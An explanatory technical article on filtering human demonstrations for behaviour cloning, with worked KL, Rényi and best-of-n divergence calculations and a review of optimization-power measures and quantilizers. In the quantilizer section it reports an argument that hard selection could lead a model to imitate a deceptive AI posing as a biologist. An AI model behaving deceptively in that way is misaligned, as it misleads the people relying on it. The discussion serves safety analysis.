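# How far demonstration-filtering rules move a policy from human behaviour, in KL divergence and bits

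## Demonstrations, filters and the distance between two distributions

Imitation learning methods train a machine to do a task from records of people doing it, called demonstrations. The earliest method, behaviour cloning, turns the problem into ordinary supervised learning, according to *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024). The model receives the situation the person faced and learns to predict what the person did next. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives a probability to every possible action in every situation. Engineers use behaviour cloning for both robot arms and language models.

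Developers often select or reweight demonstrations before training a policy on them. They keep the attempts that scored best, keep the best of several tries at each task, or keep everything and give the good attempts more weight. The resulting policy imitates a selected version of human behaviour, even if no reinforcement learning (training by trial and error against a reward) follows. Selection by score is a form of optimization, and harder selection moves the policy further from ordinary human behaviour. The distance depends on the rule and can be measured in units from information theory.

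### Why people throw demonstrations away

Human demonstrations vary in quality. Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, attribute this to human error, operating constraints and the varying skill of robot operators. Some game demonstrations come from researchers who record their own play and may not be good at the game.

A demonstration can succeed and still be a poor example for a robot to copy. In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) describe people who teach a robot to put a spoon in a rack by gripping the edge of the spoon's head, a grip that may slip when the robot copies it. The researchers started with only successful demonstrations and trained a first policy on all of them. They then trained a classifier on that policy's successes and failures, and discarded every demonstration whose average predicted chance of success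 fell below a threshold. A policy trained on the remaining demonstrations succeeded 15 to 35 percentage points more often.

Developers filter the attempts of AI models in the same way, and the same arithmetic applies. In *Marathoner* (2026), the language model Kimi K3 attempted 53,000 computer tasks in each of three software harnesses. The developers kept only the attempts that passed every test and trained a smaller model on them. They kept 40,820 attempts, about a quarter of the total if Kimi K3 made one attempt per task in each harness.

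All of these filters need a score, and a score may not measure everything that matters. The example used throughout is a set of 10,000 recorded attempts by people to clear a table with a remote-controlled robot arm, scored by speed. In 10 of the attempts, or 0.1%, the arm hits a bystander, which the score does not record. The filter keeps the fastest 1,000 attempts. If hitting people is unrelated to speed, the filter keeps one of the 10 harmful attempts on average, and the rate of harm stays at 0.1%. But careless swings may well be fast, and in the worst case the filter keeps all 10 and the rate rises to 1%.

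A score can favour faulty demonstrations. In a small simulation for *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, Bedi (2026) made 40% of the demonstrations drop the object on the way to the goal, then ranked them all using seven scoring rules that had no access to the fault labels. A score for smooth movement ranked a faulty demonstration above a clean one about three times in four. Policies trained on the demonstrations it selected succeeded 27% of the time, against 36% with no filtering, though Bedi calls this only a trend because there were just three runs per condition. The simulator is simple, and Bedi chose a fault that is hard to detect from motion alone, so the result does not show how often scores favour faulty demonstrations in real data.

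A score can pick the wrong attempts even without this kind of blind spot. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a method that selected demonstrations by their estimated effect on the policy's success outperformed methods that selected the ones people rated highest.

### Every filter is a reweighting

A trajectory is the whole sequence of situations and actions in one attempt. The base distribution, P, is the distribution of trajectories in the unfiltered human demonstrations. In the example, we assume that the 10,000 attempts are all different and make up the whole of P, so each has probability 1/10,000. In the filtered distribution, Q, each of the 1,000 attempts that the filter keeps has probability 1/1,000, and each of the others has probability 0.

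The density ratio Q(x)/P(x) is the frequency of trajectory x after filtering divided by its frequency before. Here it is 10 for every trajectory the filter keeps and 0 for the rest.

Other rules fit the same mould. Give each trajectory a non-negative weight w(x), and let W be the average weight under P. Then

Q(x) = P(x) · w(x) / W,

and the density ratio is w(x)/W. Light, Liu and Hu (2024), in *Dataset Distillation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write the loss function of behaviour cloning with exactly such a weight on each data point. They obtain a percentile filter by setting the weight to 1 where the outcome reaches a threshold and to 0 elsewhere. W is then the kept fraction, q, which is 0.1 in the example. For a rule that keeps the best of several attempts, w(x) is the chance that x beats its rivals.

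Repeating demonstrations also shifts the training distribution, even when none are removed. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), the training set can contain the same successful trajectory more than once, and every copy adds to the loss. Suppose someone keeps all 10,000 table-clearing attempts but enters the fastest 1,000 ten times each. The training set then has 19,000 entries, and the density ratio is 5.26 for the fast attempts and 0.53 for the rest.

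The density ratio always averages 1 under P, since the probabilities in Q must add up to 1. A filter can make rare human behaviour common in Q, but no choice of weights can add a trajectory that never occurs in P.

### KL divergence, worked by hand

A table of 10,000 density ratios is an awkward thing to compare, so it helps to boil it down to one number. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, the average logarithm of the density ratio over trajectories drawn from Q:

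KL(Q||P) = Σ Q(x) · ln[Q(x)/P(x)].

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms. One bit is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, and one nat is about 1.443 bits. If a filter makes every surviving trajectory twice as common, the divergence of the filtered distribution from the original is exactly one bit.

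The crudest description of the example classifies each attempt only by whether it contains the harm. We assume the worst case, in which all 10 harmful attempts pass the filter.

- Harm: P = 0.001 and Q = 0.01. The ratio is 10 and its logarithm is 2.303.
- No harm: P = 0.999 and Q = 0.99. The ratio is 0.991 and its logarithm is −0.00905.

The divergence is 0.01 × 2.303 + 0.99 × (−0.00905) = 0.0141 nats, or 0.0203 bits. This is very small, even though the robot arm hits people ten times as often. The logarithm for harm is large, but harm remains rare even after filtering, so it adds little to the average.

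The divergence over trajectories is ln 10 = 2.303 nats, or 3.32 bits, because every surviving trajectory has a density ratio of 10. This is more than 160 times larger than the previous figure, for the same filter and data.

Nearly all of the full divergence comes from fast harmless attempts replacing slow harmless ones, a change that the two-outcome divergence doesn't measure. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a decomposition for correct and incorrect answers that also applies to harmful and harmless attempts. The full divergence equals the two-outcome divergence plus the divergence inside each outcome, weighted by how often that outcome occurs under Q. The filter kept all 10 harmful attempts, so the divergence inside that group is zero. It kept 990 of the 9,990 harmless attempts, so the divergence inside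 that group is ln(9,990/990) = 2.312 nats. Weighting this by 0.99 and adding the two-outcome divergence of 0.0141 gives a total of 2.303 nats.

A KL figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what counts as an outcome. Divergences for filters below are per trajectory, except for a few labelled as counting only harm or no harm. Papers that report KL per action, or per token of text, use a smaller scale. For two policies acting in the same environment, the KL divergence over trajectories is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) proves this by writing a trajectory's probability as the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. The environment's probabilities are the same for both policies, so they cancel in the ratio. So a divergence of 2.303 nats over an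 attempt of 100 actions averages only 0.023 nats per action.

Many filters also select whole trajectories. Lee and colleagues tried ranking single moments of a demonstration, but the filter kept too much grasping and discarded the reaching that came before it, so they ranked complete attempts instead.

### Which distribution comes first

KL divergence is not symmetric. KL(P||Q) averages ln[P(x)/Q(x)] over trajectories drawn from P, and it can give a wildly different answer.

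In *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) describe demonstrators who avoid a tree by turning left half the time and right half the time. If P is the demonstrators' distribution and Q is that of a policy that always turns left, KL(Q||P) is ln 2 nats, or one bit, but KL(P||Q) is infinite because the policy never turns right. If Q is instead a policy that turns left 40% of the time, turns right 40% of the time and hits the tree the remaining 20%, KL(P||Q) is only 0.223 nats because the policy still covers everything the demonstrators did. KL(Q||P) is infinite because no demonstrator ever hit the tree.

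KL(Q||P) penalises behaviour that the humans rarely or never showed, so it is the relevant measure if the worry is that a policy will do strange and harmful things. KL(P||Q) penalises the loss of human behaviour, which can make a policy monotonous without making it dangerous, as when it always turns left.

For filters there is a more basic reason to choose KL(Q||P). *TMPO* (2026) explains term by term that an outcome adds nothing to the divergence if the first-named distribution gives it zero probability, but adds an infinite amount if only the second does. Deleting one attempt out of 10,000 therefore makes KL(P||Q) infinite, while KL(Q||P) is 0.0001 nats. KL(P||Q) is of no use for comparing filters because it is infinite whether a filter removes one attempt or 9,000. It is finite only for rules that keep some weight on every outcome. For the training set with tenfold repetition, for example,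 KL(Q||P) is 0.570 nats and KL(P||Q) is 0.412 nats.

The literature on training language models calls the two directions "reverse KL" and "forward KL". In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), for example, reverse KL puts the trained policy first and the reference policy second, and forward KL is the opposite. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues also put the trained policy first in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2025). They want a small divergence because it implies that the model has largely kept the reference model's abilities. KL(Q||P) uses the same order, with the human demonstrations as the reference.

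Ke and colleagues show that behaviour cloning minimises the KL divergence with the demonstrator first and the learner second, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the same account of supervised fine-tuning, the equivalent step for language models. Training on filtered demonstrations therefore shrinks KL(Q||policy), which measures how badly the policy copies its data. KL(policy||P) puts the policy first and measures something different, how far the trained policy is from the people.

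### The Rényi family and the maximum density ratio

Because KL is an average, it can hide a large ratio on a rare event, as the figure of 0.0141 nats did. The Rényi divergences are a family with a dial for this. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, collect their properties. With Q as the filtered distribution, the divergence of order α is

D_α(Q||P) = 1/(α − 1) · ln Σ Q(x)^α · P(x)^(1−α).

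As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL divergence. Increasing α gives more weight to the largest density ratios, and at infinite order the divergence is the logarithm of the maximum density ratio. The divergence never decreases as α increases.

With two outcomes, harm and no harm, the sum at order 2 is 0.01²/0.001 + 0.99²/0.999 = 1.081, and its natural logarithm is 0.078. The table lists this and the other values in nats.

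| Case | Order 1 (KL) | Order 2 | Infinite order | Maximum density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the fastest 1,000, counting only harm or no harm | 0.014 | 0.078 | 2.303 | 10 |
| Keep the fastest 1,000, per trajectory | 2.303 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 10 |
| Keep all, enter the fastest 1,000 ten times, per trajectory | 0.570 | 1.105 | 1.661 | 5.26 |

In the first row, the tenfold rise in harm is nearly invisible at order 1, which takes an average, but obvious at infinite order. This is why the maximum density ratio is attractive as a safety measure. The second row is the same at every order because everything that survives the filter has the same ratio. Van Erven and Harremoës give this as a general property of restricting a distribution to a subset. In the third row the ratios differ, so the divergence changes with the order.

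### The policy and its data

These numbers describe a dataset, and they describe a policy only to the extent that the policy behaves like the data it learned from. The calculations for each filtering rule, and for the harm each rule permits, will assume that the cloned policy produces trajectories with exactly the distribution Q.

This idealisation has some support. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) gives a bound for cloning with the logarithmic loss when the expert is deterministic. The squared Hellinger distance (another measure of the gap between two distributions) between the learner's trajectories and the expert's is at most 2·ln(|Π|/δ)/n, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies, δ is the probability that the guarantee fails and n is the number of demonstrations. The length of the task does not appear in the bound. The gap shrinks as n grows, but it can close completely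 only if one of the candidates matches the expert. Real training falls short of the ideal because data are finite and no policy controls the randomness in its environment, and a cloned policy can be further from P than Q is.

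## Keeping the top fraction of demonstrations

The simplest filter ranks demonstrations by score and keeps the top fraction q. Keeping the fastest tenth of the table-clearing attempts moved the data by ln 10 nats, and a short derivation extends this result to any q.

### Why the divergence is log(1/q)

Before filtering, the surviving trajectories have a total probability of q. Afterwards their total is 1. The filter leaves their proportions alone, so every survivor becomes 1/q times as common, and everything else gets a density ratio of 0. Q contains only survivors, so

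KL(Q||P) = ln(1/q).

The Rényi divergences give the same answer. For a positive order α other than 1, the sum in the definition runs over the survivors, where Q(x) = P(x)/q:

Σ Q(x)^α · P(x)^(1−α) = q^(−α) · Σ P(x) = q^(−α) · q = q^(1−α).

The logarithm of this is (α − 1) · ln(1/q). The definition then divides by α − 1, which leaves ln(1/q) and removes α, as van Erven and Harremoës point out. The divergence of infinite order is also ln(1/q), because the maximum density ratio is 1/q.

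| Kept fraction q | Density ratio of survivors | Divergence in nats | Divergence in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.693 | 1.000 |
| 25% | 4 | 1.386 | 2.000 |
| 10% | 10 | 2.303 | 3.322 |
| 1% | 100 | 4.605 | 6.644 |

Each halving of the kept fraction adds one bit to the KL divergence. When one filter follows another, their divergences add. Keeping the fastest half of the attempts, and then the fastest fifth of that half, leaves a tenth of the data and gives a divergence of ln 2 + ln 5 = ln 10 nats.

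The derivation holds whatever the score measures. A filter that kept the slowest tenth of the attempts would also move the data by 2.303 nats. The figure measures only how selective the filter is, so a developer has to look at the attempts it kept to find out what it selected for.

### Percentile cloning and pass/fail tests

Percentile behaviour cloning trains a policy by behaviour cloning on the top-scoring part of a dataset. *Decision Transformer* (2021) proposed it as a comparison for its own model, a neural network that predicts the next action from recent history and a target for the reward still to come. To test whether the network was simply imitating the best part of its data, the researchers compared it with cloning on the top 10%, 25%, 40% and 100%. These filters move the data by a KL divergence of 2.303, 1.386, 0.916 and 0 nats. Finding the best percentage required running the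 trained policies in the environment, which gave percentile cloning an advantage. Even so, the Decision Transformer was competitive with the best percentage on most tasks.

A filter that keeps the top X% of demonstrations can count time steps or whole trajectories, and the two methods keep different data if episodes vary in length. *Decision Transformer* ranks single time steps by the total reward of the episode they came from and keeps the top X%. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) keeps whole trajectories whose final return is in the top X%.

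Results from Light and colleagues show how large the gap can be. They recorded trained agents playing three video games and filtered the recordings at several percentages. Their 10% filter kept 2,027 of 10,450 data points (19%) in the game Bigfish, but only 392 of 4,837 (8%) in Jumper. This is probably because they ranked whole episodes, and high-scoring episodes ran long in Bigfish and short in Jumper. If so, the divergence per episode is 2.303 nats in both games, but calculating it from data points would give 1.64 nats for Bigfish and 2.51 for Jumper. Scoring by speed always creates this kind of mismatch because fast attempts are short. The fastest tenth of the table-clearing attempts therefore contains less than a tenth of the recorded moments.

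Strict filtering did not help in those games. On levels that appeared in the recordings, policies trained on the top 10% of demonstrations scored lower in all three games than policies trained on the top 25%, the top 40% or all of them. In Jumper, the average score was 1.79 with the top 10% and 2.32 with no filter. The recordings came from agents that already played well, so a filter had little bad play to remove. Scores also varied so much that the differences may be noise.

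Pass/fail filtering keeps every attempt that passes a test, so q is the pass rate. The filter moves the data by 0.105 nats if 90% of attempts pass and by 4.605 nats if 1% pass. In *Marathoner*, a quarter of attempts passed the tests, which corresponds to about two bits. A developer who uses a percentile filter chooses the divergence in advance. With a pass/fail filter, the divergence depends on how hard the test is and how skilled the demonstrators are, so the same test filters beginners more heavily than experts. A single overall pass rate can also hide large differences between tasks.

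### Filters that involve chance

Some filters do not make a definite decision about each trajectory. A developer may delete half the data at random to save computing time, or a faulty timer may put attempts in the wrong order. Let k(x) be the probability that the filter keeps trajectory x. The kept fraction q is then the average of k(x) under P. Using k(x) as the weight in the general formula for reweighting gives

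Q(x)/P(x) = k(x)/q.

A probability cannot exceed 1, so the density ratio cannot exceed 1/q. Taking the logarithm and averaging over Q gives the KL divergence:

KL(Q||P) = ln(1/q) + E_Q[ln k(x)],

where E_Q means the average over Q. The logarithm of k(x) is zero if the filter is certain to keep x and negative otherwise. The KL divergence is therefore at most ln(1/q), and reaches it only if the filter is certain to keep every trajectory that it ever keeps. The same ceiling holds for every Rényi order, since none of them exceeds the logarithm of the maximum density ratio.

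Random deletion is the extreme case. Every trajectory has k(x) = q, so the divergence is ln(1/q) + ln q = 0. The formula averages over the filter's random choices and treats the recorded attempts as a sample from a wider population of human attempts. A random 1,000 of 10,000 attempts is therefore a smaller sample from the same population, even though that particular list differs from the original. Random deletion still makes the model copy the demonstrations less accurately, because it has fewer to learn from.

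The share of data a developer throws away can overstate the shift. Suppose 40% of attempts pass a test and the developer trains on a random half of the passes. The divergence is ln 2.5 = 0.916 nats, because choosing randomly among the passes adds nothing. Calculating it from the 20% of attempts that remain would give ln 5 = 1.609 nats.

Filtering by a noisy score falls between deleting attempts at random and ranking them exactly. Suppose the timer in the table-clearing example is unreliable, so that the 1,000 attempts the filter keeps include, on average, only 600 of the fastest 1,000 and 400 of the other 9,000. We assume that attempts within each group are equally likely to be kept.

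- Fast attempts: k = 0.6, so the density ratio is 6.
- Other attempts: k = 400/9,000 = 0.044, so the density ratio is 0.444.

The divergence is 0.6 × ln 6 + 0.4 × ln 0.444 = 0.751 nats, about a third of the 2.303 nats for an exact timer. The filter discards just as many demonstrations but selects much less strongly for speed.

Chance reduces the divergence only when it lies outside the trajectory. Timer error is an example, because the same attempt could have received a different time. Luck during the attempt doesn't reduce the divergence, because it is part of the trajectory. If a cup happens to roll into the bin and saves ten seconds, a filter with an exact timer will keep that trajectory every time.

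Conversely, a filter can reproduce any reweighting whose density ratio Q(x)/P(x) never exceeds some number M. The filter keeps x with probability Q(x)/(M·P(x)), which keeps 1/M of the data on average. For example, entering the fastest 1,000 of 10,000 attempts ten times each is equivalent to keeping all 1,000 and a random tenth of the others. This filter keeps 1,900 attempts, so q is 0.19 and 1/q is 5.26, the maximum density ratio found earlier for the repeated data.

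### Yudkowsky's bits of optimization

An older measure of optimization, also in bits, is easy to confuse with KL divergence. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested scoring an optimizer by s, the share of possible outcomes that rank at least as high in preference as the one it achieved. Its optimization power is −log2(s) bits, so a smaller share means a higher score. The second-best of eight equally likely outcomes has s = 2/8 and scores 2 bits, and a one-in-a-million outcome scores 19.9.

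The share depends on how likely each outcome would be without the optimizer. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes this explicit by defining s as the probability, under a default distribution, of doing at least this well. It also defines an action's power as the average over the outcomes it may lead to. For filtered demonstrations, the natural default is P and the natural ranking is by score. The fastest of the 10,000 table-clearing attempts then gets log2(10,000) = 13.3 bits, and the attempt ranked 1,000th gets 3.32 bits.

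An unfiltered attempt does not score zero on average. Half of all attempts score at least one bit, a quarter at least two and an eighth at least three. If there are no ties, s is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average of −ln(s) over that range is exactly 1 nat, or 1.443 bits. After a top-q filter, s is spread evenly between 0 and q. Write s as q·v, with v spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then −ln(s) = ln(1/q) − ln(v), and its average is

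ln(1/q) + 1 nats.

The filter therefore raises average optimization power by ln(1/q), which is also its KL divergence. The two are equal when the filter keeps the top of an exact ranking, but they can easily differ otherwise, as the table shows for the table-clearing data.

| What the policy imitates | KL divergence in nats | Average optimization power in nats |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 0 | 1.00 |
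| A random tenth | 0 | 1.00 |
| The fastest tenth | 2.30 | 3.30 |
| The slowest tenth | 2.30 | 0.05 |
| Only the attempt ranked 1,000th | 9.21 | 2.30 |

KL divergence measures how far the whole distribution has moved in any direction, while optimization power measures only how high the outcomes rank. A policy that always repeats the attempt ranked 1,000th has moved very far from human behaviour, since people behave in thousands of other ways, but its result is only moderately fast.

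Pass/fail scores have only two ranks, so the extra nat disappears. The share of outcomes at least as good as a pass is the pass rate q, so every pass scores exactly log2(1/q) bits. Every failure scores zero, because all outcomes are at least as good as a failure.

### Objections to the measure

Optimization power depends only on rank, so many bits may yield only a tiny improvement. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) describes an AI that would be nothing to fear because its solution, though ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one, is barely better. Commenters replied that the small gain is due to the problem being solved. If half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, one bit gets nearly all the value and another hundred bits add almost none. The reply is fair, but it implies that bits alone are a poor guide to results. For example, if the fastest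 tenth of attempts finish one second sooner than the average, keeping only those attempts takes 3.32 bits of filtering and saves one second on average.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tried to account for the size of improvements by replacing the share of probability with a share of expected value, counted upwards from the worst possible outcome. But adding one terrible outcome that never happens can push this measure arbitrarily close to zero, because nearly all the value then comes from avoiding that outcome.

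Other critics object to the default distribution. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that someone who knew exactly how an optimizer worked would never be surprised by its results, so for that person nothing would count as an optimizer. The reply was that the measure uses the surprise a person would feel if they believed no optimizer was present, however much they actually know. Another commenter thought that finding the right default was most of the problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and a default that captures this already contains most of the information the measure is supposed to provide.

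This worry applies less to filters, because the unfiltered demonstrations supply the default. Someone still has to choose whose demonstrations to record, and the same attempt scores more bits against beginners than against experts. Yudkowsky similarly argues that people take their own ability as the baseline, so they give little credit for solutions that seem obvious to them. Almost any human attempt to clear a table would score an enormous number of bits against random motor commands, but the average attempt scores 1.443 bits against other people's attempts.

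Using the measure to detect an optimizer also raises a statistical objection. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compared the measure to a p-value, which gives the chance of a result at least this extreme rather than the chance of the result itself. Suppose every possible optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits. Then a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance alone produces something that good only once in 1,024 tries. The objection seems right, so we can't infer from one fast attempt that somebody filtered the data. It doesn't affect the averages above, where the filter is known.

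The measure also doesn't account for how hard an outcome is to find. One critic compared subtraction with finding values that make a logical formula true. A random guess can be equally likely to succeed at both, but subtraction is easy and nobody knows a fast general method for the logical problem. Yudkowsky answered a similar complaint by distinguishing optimization power from impressiveness. He deliberately left the search method out of the definition because a problem that one mind can't solve may be easy for another.

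A critic of the 2012 post objected that exhaustive search, which tries everything and picks the best, would get the highest possible score. The post's author replied that the score already accounts for limits on time and memory, because a system that runs out of time achieves nothing. The critic largely accepted this, but noted that the score is undefined until somebody specifies the limits, because ten minutes of exhaustive search and ten years of it get different scores. For filters, the resource that matters is the number of attempts, which is easy to specify.

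### What each bit costs

A top-q filter needs 1/q attempts for each one it keeps, so the number of attempts grows exponentially with the divergence. Keeping one demonstration takes ten attempts at 3.32 bits, 100 at 6.64 bits and about a million at 20 bits.

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), Adam Jermyn uses this arithmetic against quantilizers, agents that act at random from the top q fraction of a trusted base distribution. He argues that the natural way to build one is to train a model on human actions, draw about 1/q samples from it and return the best. This takes 1/q times the computation but adds only about log(1/q) of optimization. Jermyn thinks developers would probably do better to train a bigger model for longer.

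He also doubts that this selection improves safety. The base distribution was the reason for trusting the agent, but a smaller q makes the agent more capable by selecting actions that are less likely under that distribution. A model asked for excellent biology may start by imitating a capable living biologist. With enough samples, it may imitate a biologist more capable than any who is likely to exist, or a deceptive AI pretending to be a biologist.

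A commenter replied that Jermyn had chosen the wrong comparison, because quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that do not imitate people at all, when the base distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering. The commenter expected the trade-off between filtering and safety to matter less than flaws in the base distribution. They agreed that the amount of compute needed was a real problem, but suggested getting around it by training a student model on the filtered data.

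When a developer trains on filtered demonstrations, the rejected attempts are all made before training, and afterwards the policy needs one sample per action instead of 1/q. If the policy copied its data perfectly, it would be a quantilizer over human trajectories. This answers the objection about repeated sampling at run time, but somebody still has to produce the attempts. A training set of 1,000 demonstrations takes 10,000 attempts at q = 10% and 100,000 at q = 1%. At 20 bits, where q is about one in a million, it would take about a billion, far more than people operating a robot arm could produce.

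Repeated training can reduce the number of attempts needed to reach a given divergence. Another commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* described a scheme in which the model's own attempts go back into its training data, so that the typical score rises over time. A strict version might have three rounds, each keeping the top tenth of 10,000 attempts and training the next policy on those. If every policy copied its data perfectly, the final training set would match the top 0.1% of the original human attempts. This would take 30,000 attempts, while a single filter would need a million to leave the same 1,000 survivors. The divergence from human behaviour would be ln 1,000 = 6.91 nats in both cases.

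Jermyn replied that a gradual climb might avoid a sudden jump from imitating people to imitating a deceptive AI, but he did not find this very comforting, because a smooth path could also lead from an average human to a dangerous model.

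## Keeping the best of n attempts

Best-of-n draws n attempts at the same task and keeps only the one with the highest score, whereas a top-fraction filter ranks all the attempts in one list, whatever the task. Suppose the 10,000 table-clearing attempts come from 1,000 tables, with ten attempts at each. Keeping the fastest tenth of the whole list would favour tables that are easy to clear. Best-of-10 also keeps 1,000 demonstrations, but it takes one from each table, so the mix of tables stays the same and the filtered data differ from the original only in how people clear the tables.

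Developers often apply the rule while a language model is in use, by sampling n answers and returning the best. They also use it to make training data. Beirami and colleagues give the example of Llama 2, which its developers fine-tuned on best-of-n answers. Fine-tuning on best-of-n answers minimises KL(Q||policy), as *BOND* (2024) notes, and so does other cloning on filtered data.

### From score rank to KL divergence

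Let u be the share of P that scores no higher than a given attempt, so that u is near 0 for the slowest attempts and near 1 for the fastest. We assume for now that scores are continuous and never tie. Then u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under P.

An attempt survives if it beats its n − 1 rivals. Each rival ranks below it with probability u, so the attempt's weight is u^(n−1). The average of u^(n−1) between 0 and 1 is 1/n, and dividing the weight by its average gives the density ratio:

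Q(x)/P(x) = n·u^(n−1).

With n = 10, the very fastest attempts become ten times as common. An attempt at u = 0.9 becomes 3.9 times as common, and a median attempt becomes about 51 times rarer. Only the top 22.6% of attempts become more common.

Averaging the logarithm of this ratio under Q gives ln n + (n − 1)·E_Q[ln u]. Under Q, the rank u has density n·u^(n−1), and the average of ln u is −1/n. So

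KL(Q||P) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL divergence for best-of-n is slightly less than ln n. OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains this by comparing best-of-n to keeping the top 1/n of the distribution, which is roughly similar and would give ln n.

| n | KL in nats | KL in bits | Top fraction with the same KL | Log of maximum density ratio, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.279 | 82.4% | 0.693 |
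| 10 | 1.403 | 2.024 | 24.6% | 2.303 |
| 100 | 3.615 | 5.216 | 2.69% | 4.605 |
| 1,000 | 5.909 | 8.525 | 0.27% | 6.908 |

The correction is needed because best-of-n always keeps one attempt, even when all n are mediocre. The best of ten attempts falls outside the top tenth of the distribution 35% of the time. Best-of-n therefore needs more attempts than a top-fraction filter to reach the same divergence. OpenAI calculates that 10 nats would take an n of around 60,000, while a top-fraction filter needs about 22,000 attempts for each one it keeps.

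### An equality that was really an upper bound

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives the formula in a footnote as the analytical value of the KL divergence. According to OpenAI's post, it is exact if the base distribution has no point masses, meaning that no single outcome has a positive probability. Language models don't meet that condition, because they choose from a finite set of answers and some answers are very likely, but researchers applied the formula to them anyway. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) to study how selecting hard on an imperfect reward can lower true quality. Beirami and colleagues list several more papers that treated it as an equality.

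Beirami and colleagues disproved the equality with an example as simple as a coin toss. A model has two possible outputs, 0 and 1, each with probability 1/2, and the score prefers 1. Best-of-n returns 0 only if all n samples are 0, which has probability 1/2^n. The divergence is therefore

KL(Q||P) = ln 2 − h(1/2^n),

where h(p) = −p·ln p − (1 − p)·ln(1 − p) is the entropy of a two-way choice. At n = 10 the true divergence is 0.685 nats and the formula gives 1.403. At n = 1,000 the true figure is 0.693 and the formula gives 5.909. The true divergence can never exceed ln 2, because a policy that always outputs 1 has only doubled that output's frequency.

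The continuous formula, ln n − (n − 1)/n, is an upper bound in general. This follows from the earlier split of a divergence into a part between outcomes and a part inside each one. An outcome with positive probability occupies an interval of ranks, from a (the share of P that scores strictly lower) to b (the share that scores no higher), and best-of-n returns it with probability b^n − a^n. The continuous formula also counts a shift towards the upper end of that interval, but no such shift exists because everything in the interval is the same outcome. Removing this inner part can only reduce the divergence.

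Tied scores have the same effect even when every trajectory is different. If a developer breaks ties at random, tied attempts share one interval and get the same density ratio. With a pass/fail score and a pass rate of p, the divergence of best-of-n can't exceed ln(1/p), which is the divergence from keeping every passing attempt and discarding the rest.

The mistake had little effect on the conclusions of the papers that made it. Beirami and colleagues point out that it overstates how far best-of-n moves a policy, so published comparisons of reward against KL made best-of-n look worse than it is. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, for example, policies trained with reinforcement learning had moved further from the baseline than best-of-n policies with the same average reward, and correcting the formula widens that difference.

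*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) still states the equality as a theorem, although Beirami and colleagues place that work in the limiting case where the probability of every answer approaches zero and the equality holds. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), by Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues including Beirami, presents the formula as an upper bound that is tight under some assumptions.

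### How large the gap can be

Beirami and colleagues bound the gap between the formula and the true divergence from both sides, for the case where no two outcomes have the same score. The gap is at most

2n(n − 1) · Σ P(x)².

The sum is the probability that two independent draws from P are identical. If no outcome has a probability above δ, the gap is at most 2n(n − 1)·δ. For draws from the list of 10,000 distinct table-clearing attempts, δ is 1/10,000, so at n = 10 the formula is wrong by at most 0.018 nats. The bound is crude. At n = 1,000 the bound is 200 nats, while the formula gives 5.9 nats and the real gap is about 0.0004 nats.

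The lower bound on the gap depends on ε, the probability under P of the highest-scoring outcome. Once n is much larger than 1/ε, the gap is at least about ln(nε) − 1 and keeps growing. At that size, nearly every batch contains the best outcome, so drawing more samples hardly changes what the rule returns. In the coin example, ε is 1/2 and the gap at n = 1,000 is ln 500 − 0.999 = 5.216 nats.

In between, the true divergence can rise in steps, while the formula rises smoothly. Beirami and colleagues constructed an example with 200 outcomes, in which the best three had probabilities of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. The divergence began to level off, then rose again when n reached about 1,000 and the second-best outcome started to appear. It levelled off again until n reached about 100,000, when the best outcome started to appear.

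They also propose an estimator for use when the formula is unreliable. It takes ε to be the probability under P of the outcome that best-of-n actually returned, and computes

d = (1 − ε)^n · [ln n + (n − 1)·ln(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − ε)^n] · ln([1 − (1 − ε)^n]/ε).

The expression treats the returned outcome as a single block at the top of the ranking and all lower-ranked outcomes as continuous. For the coin at n = 10, it gives 0.687 nats, while the true value is 0.685. The expression's value is never higher than the old formula's.

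If ε is the probability of the best possible outcome, d is a proven upper bound on the divergence. If ε is instead the probability of the outcome actually returned, Beirami and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that d is an upper bound on average. Tens of thousands of random numerical tests support the conjecture. The estimate can also vary a lot between batches when a rare, high-scoring outcome appears in only some of them. They tested the estimator on a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model. On prompts whose answers vary little, such as a question about the capital of France, the old formula was loose even at n of about 20, and the estimator did considerably better.

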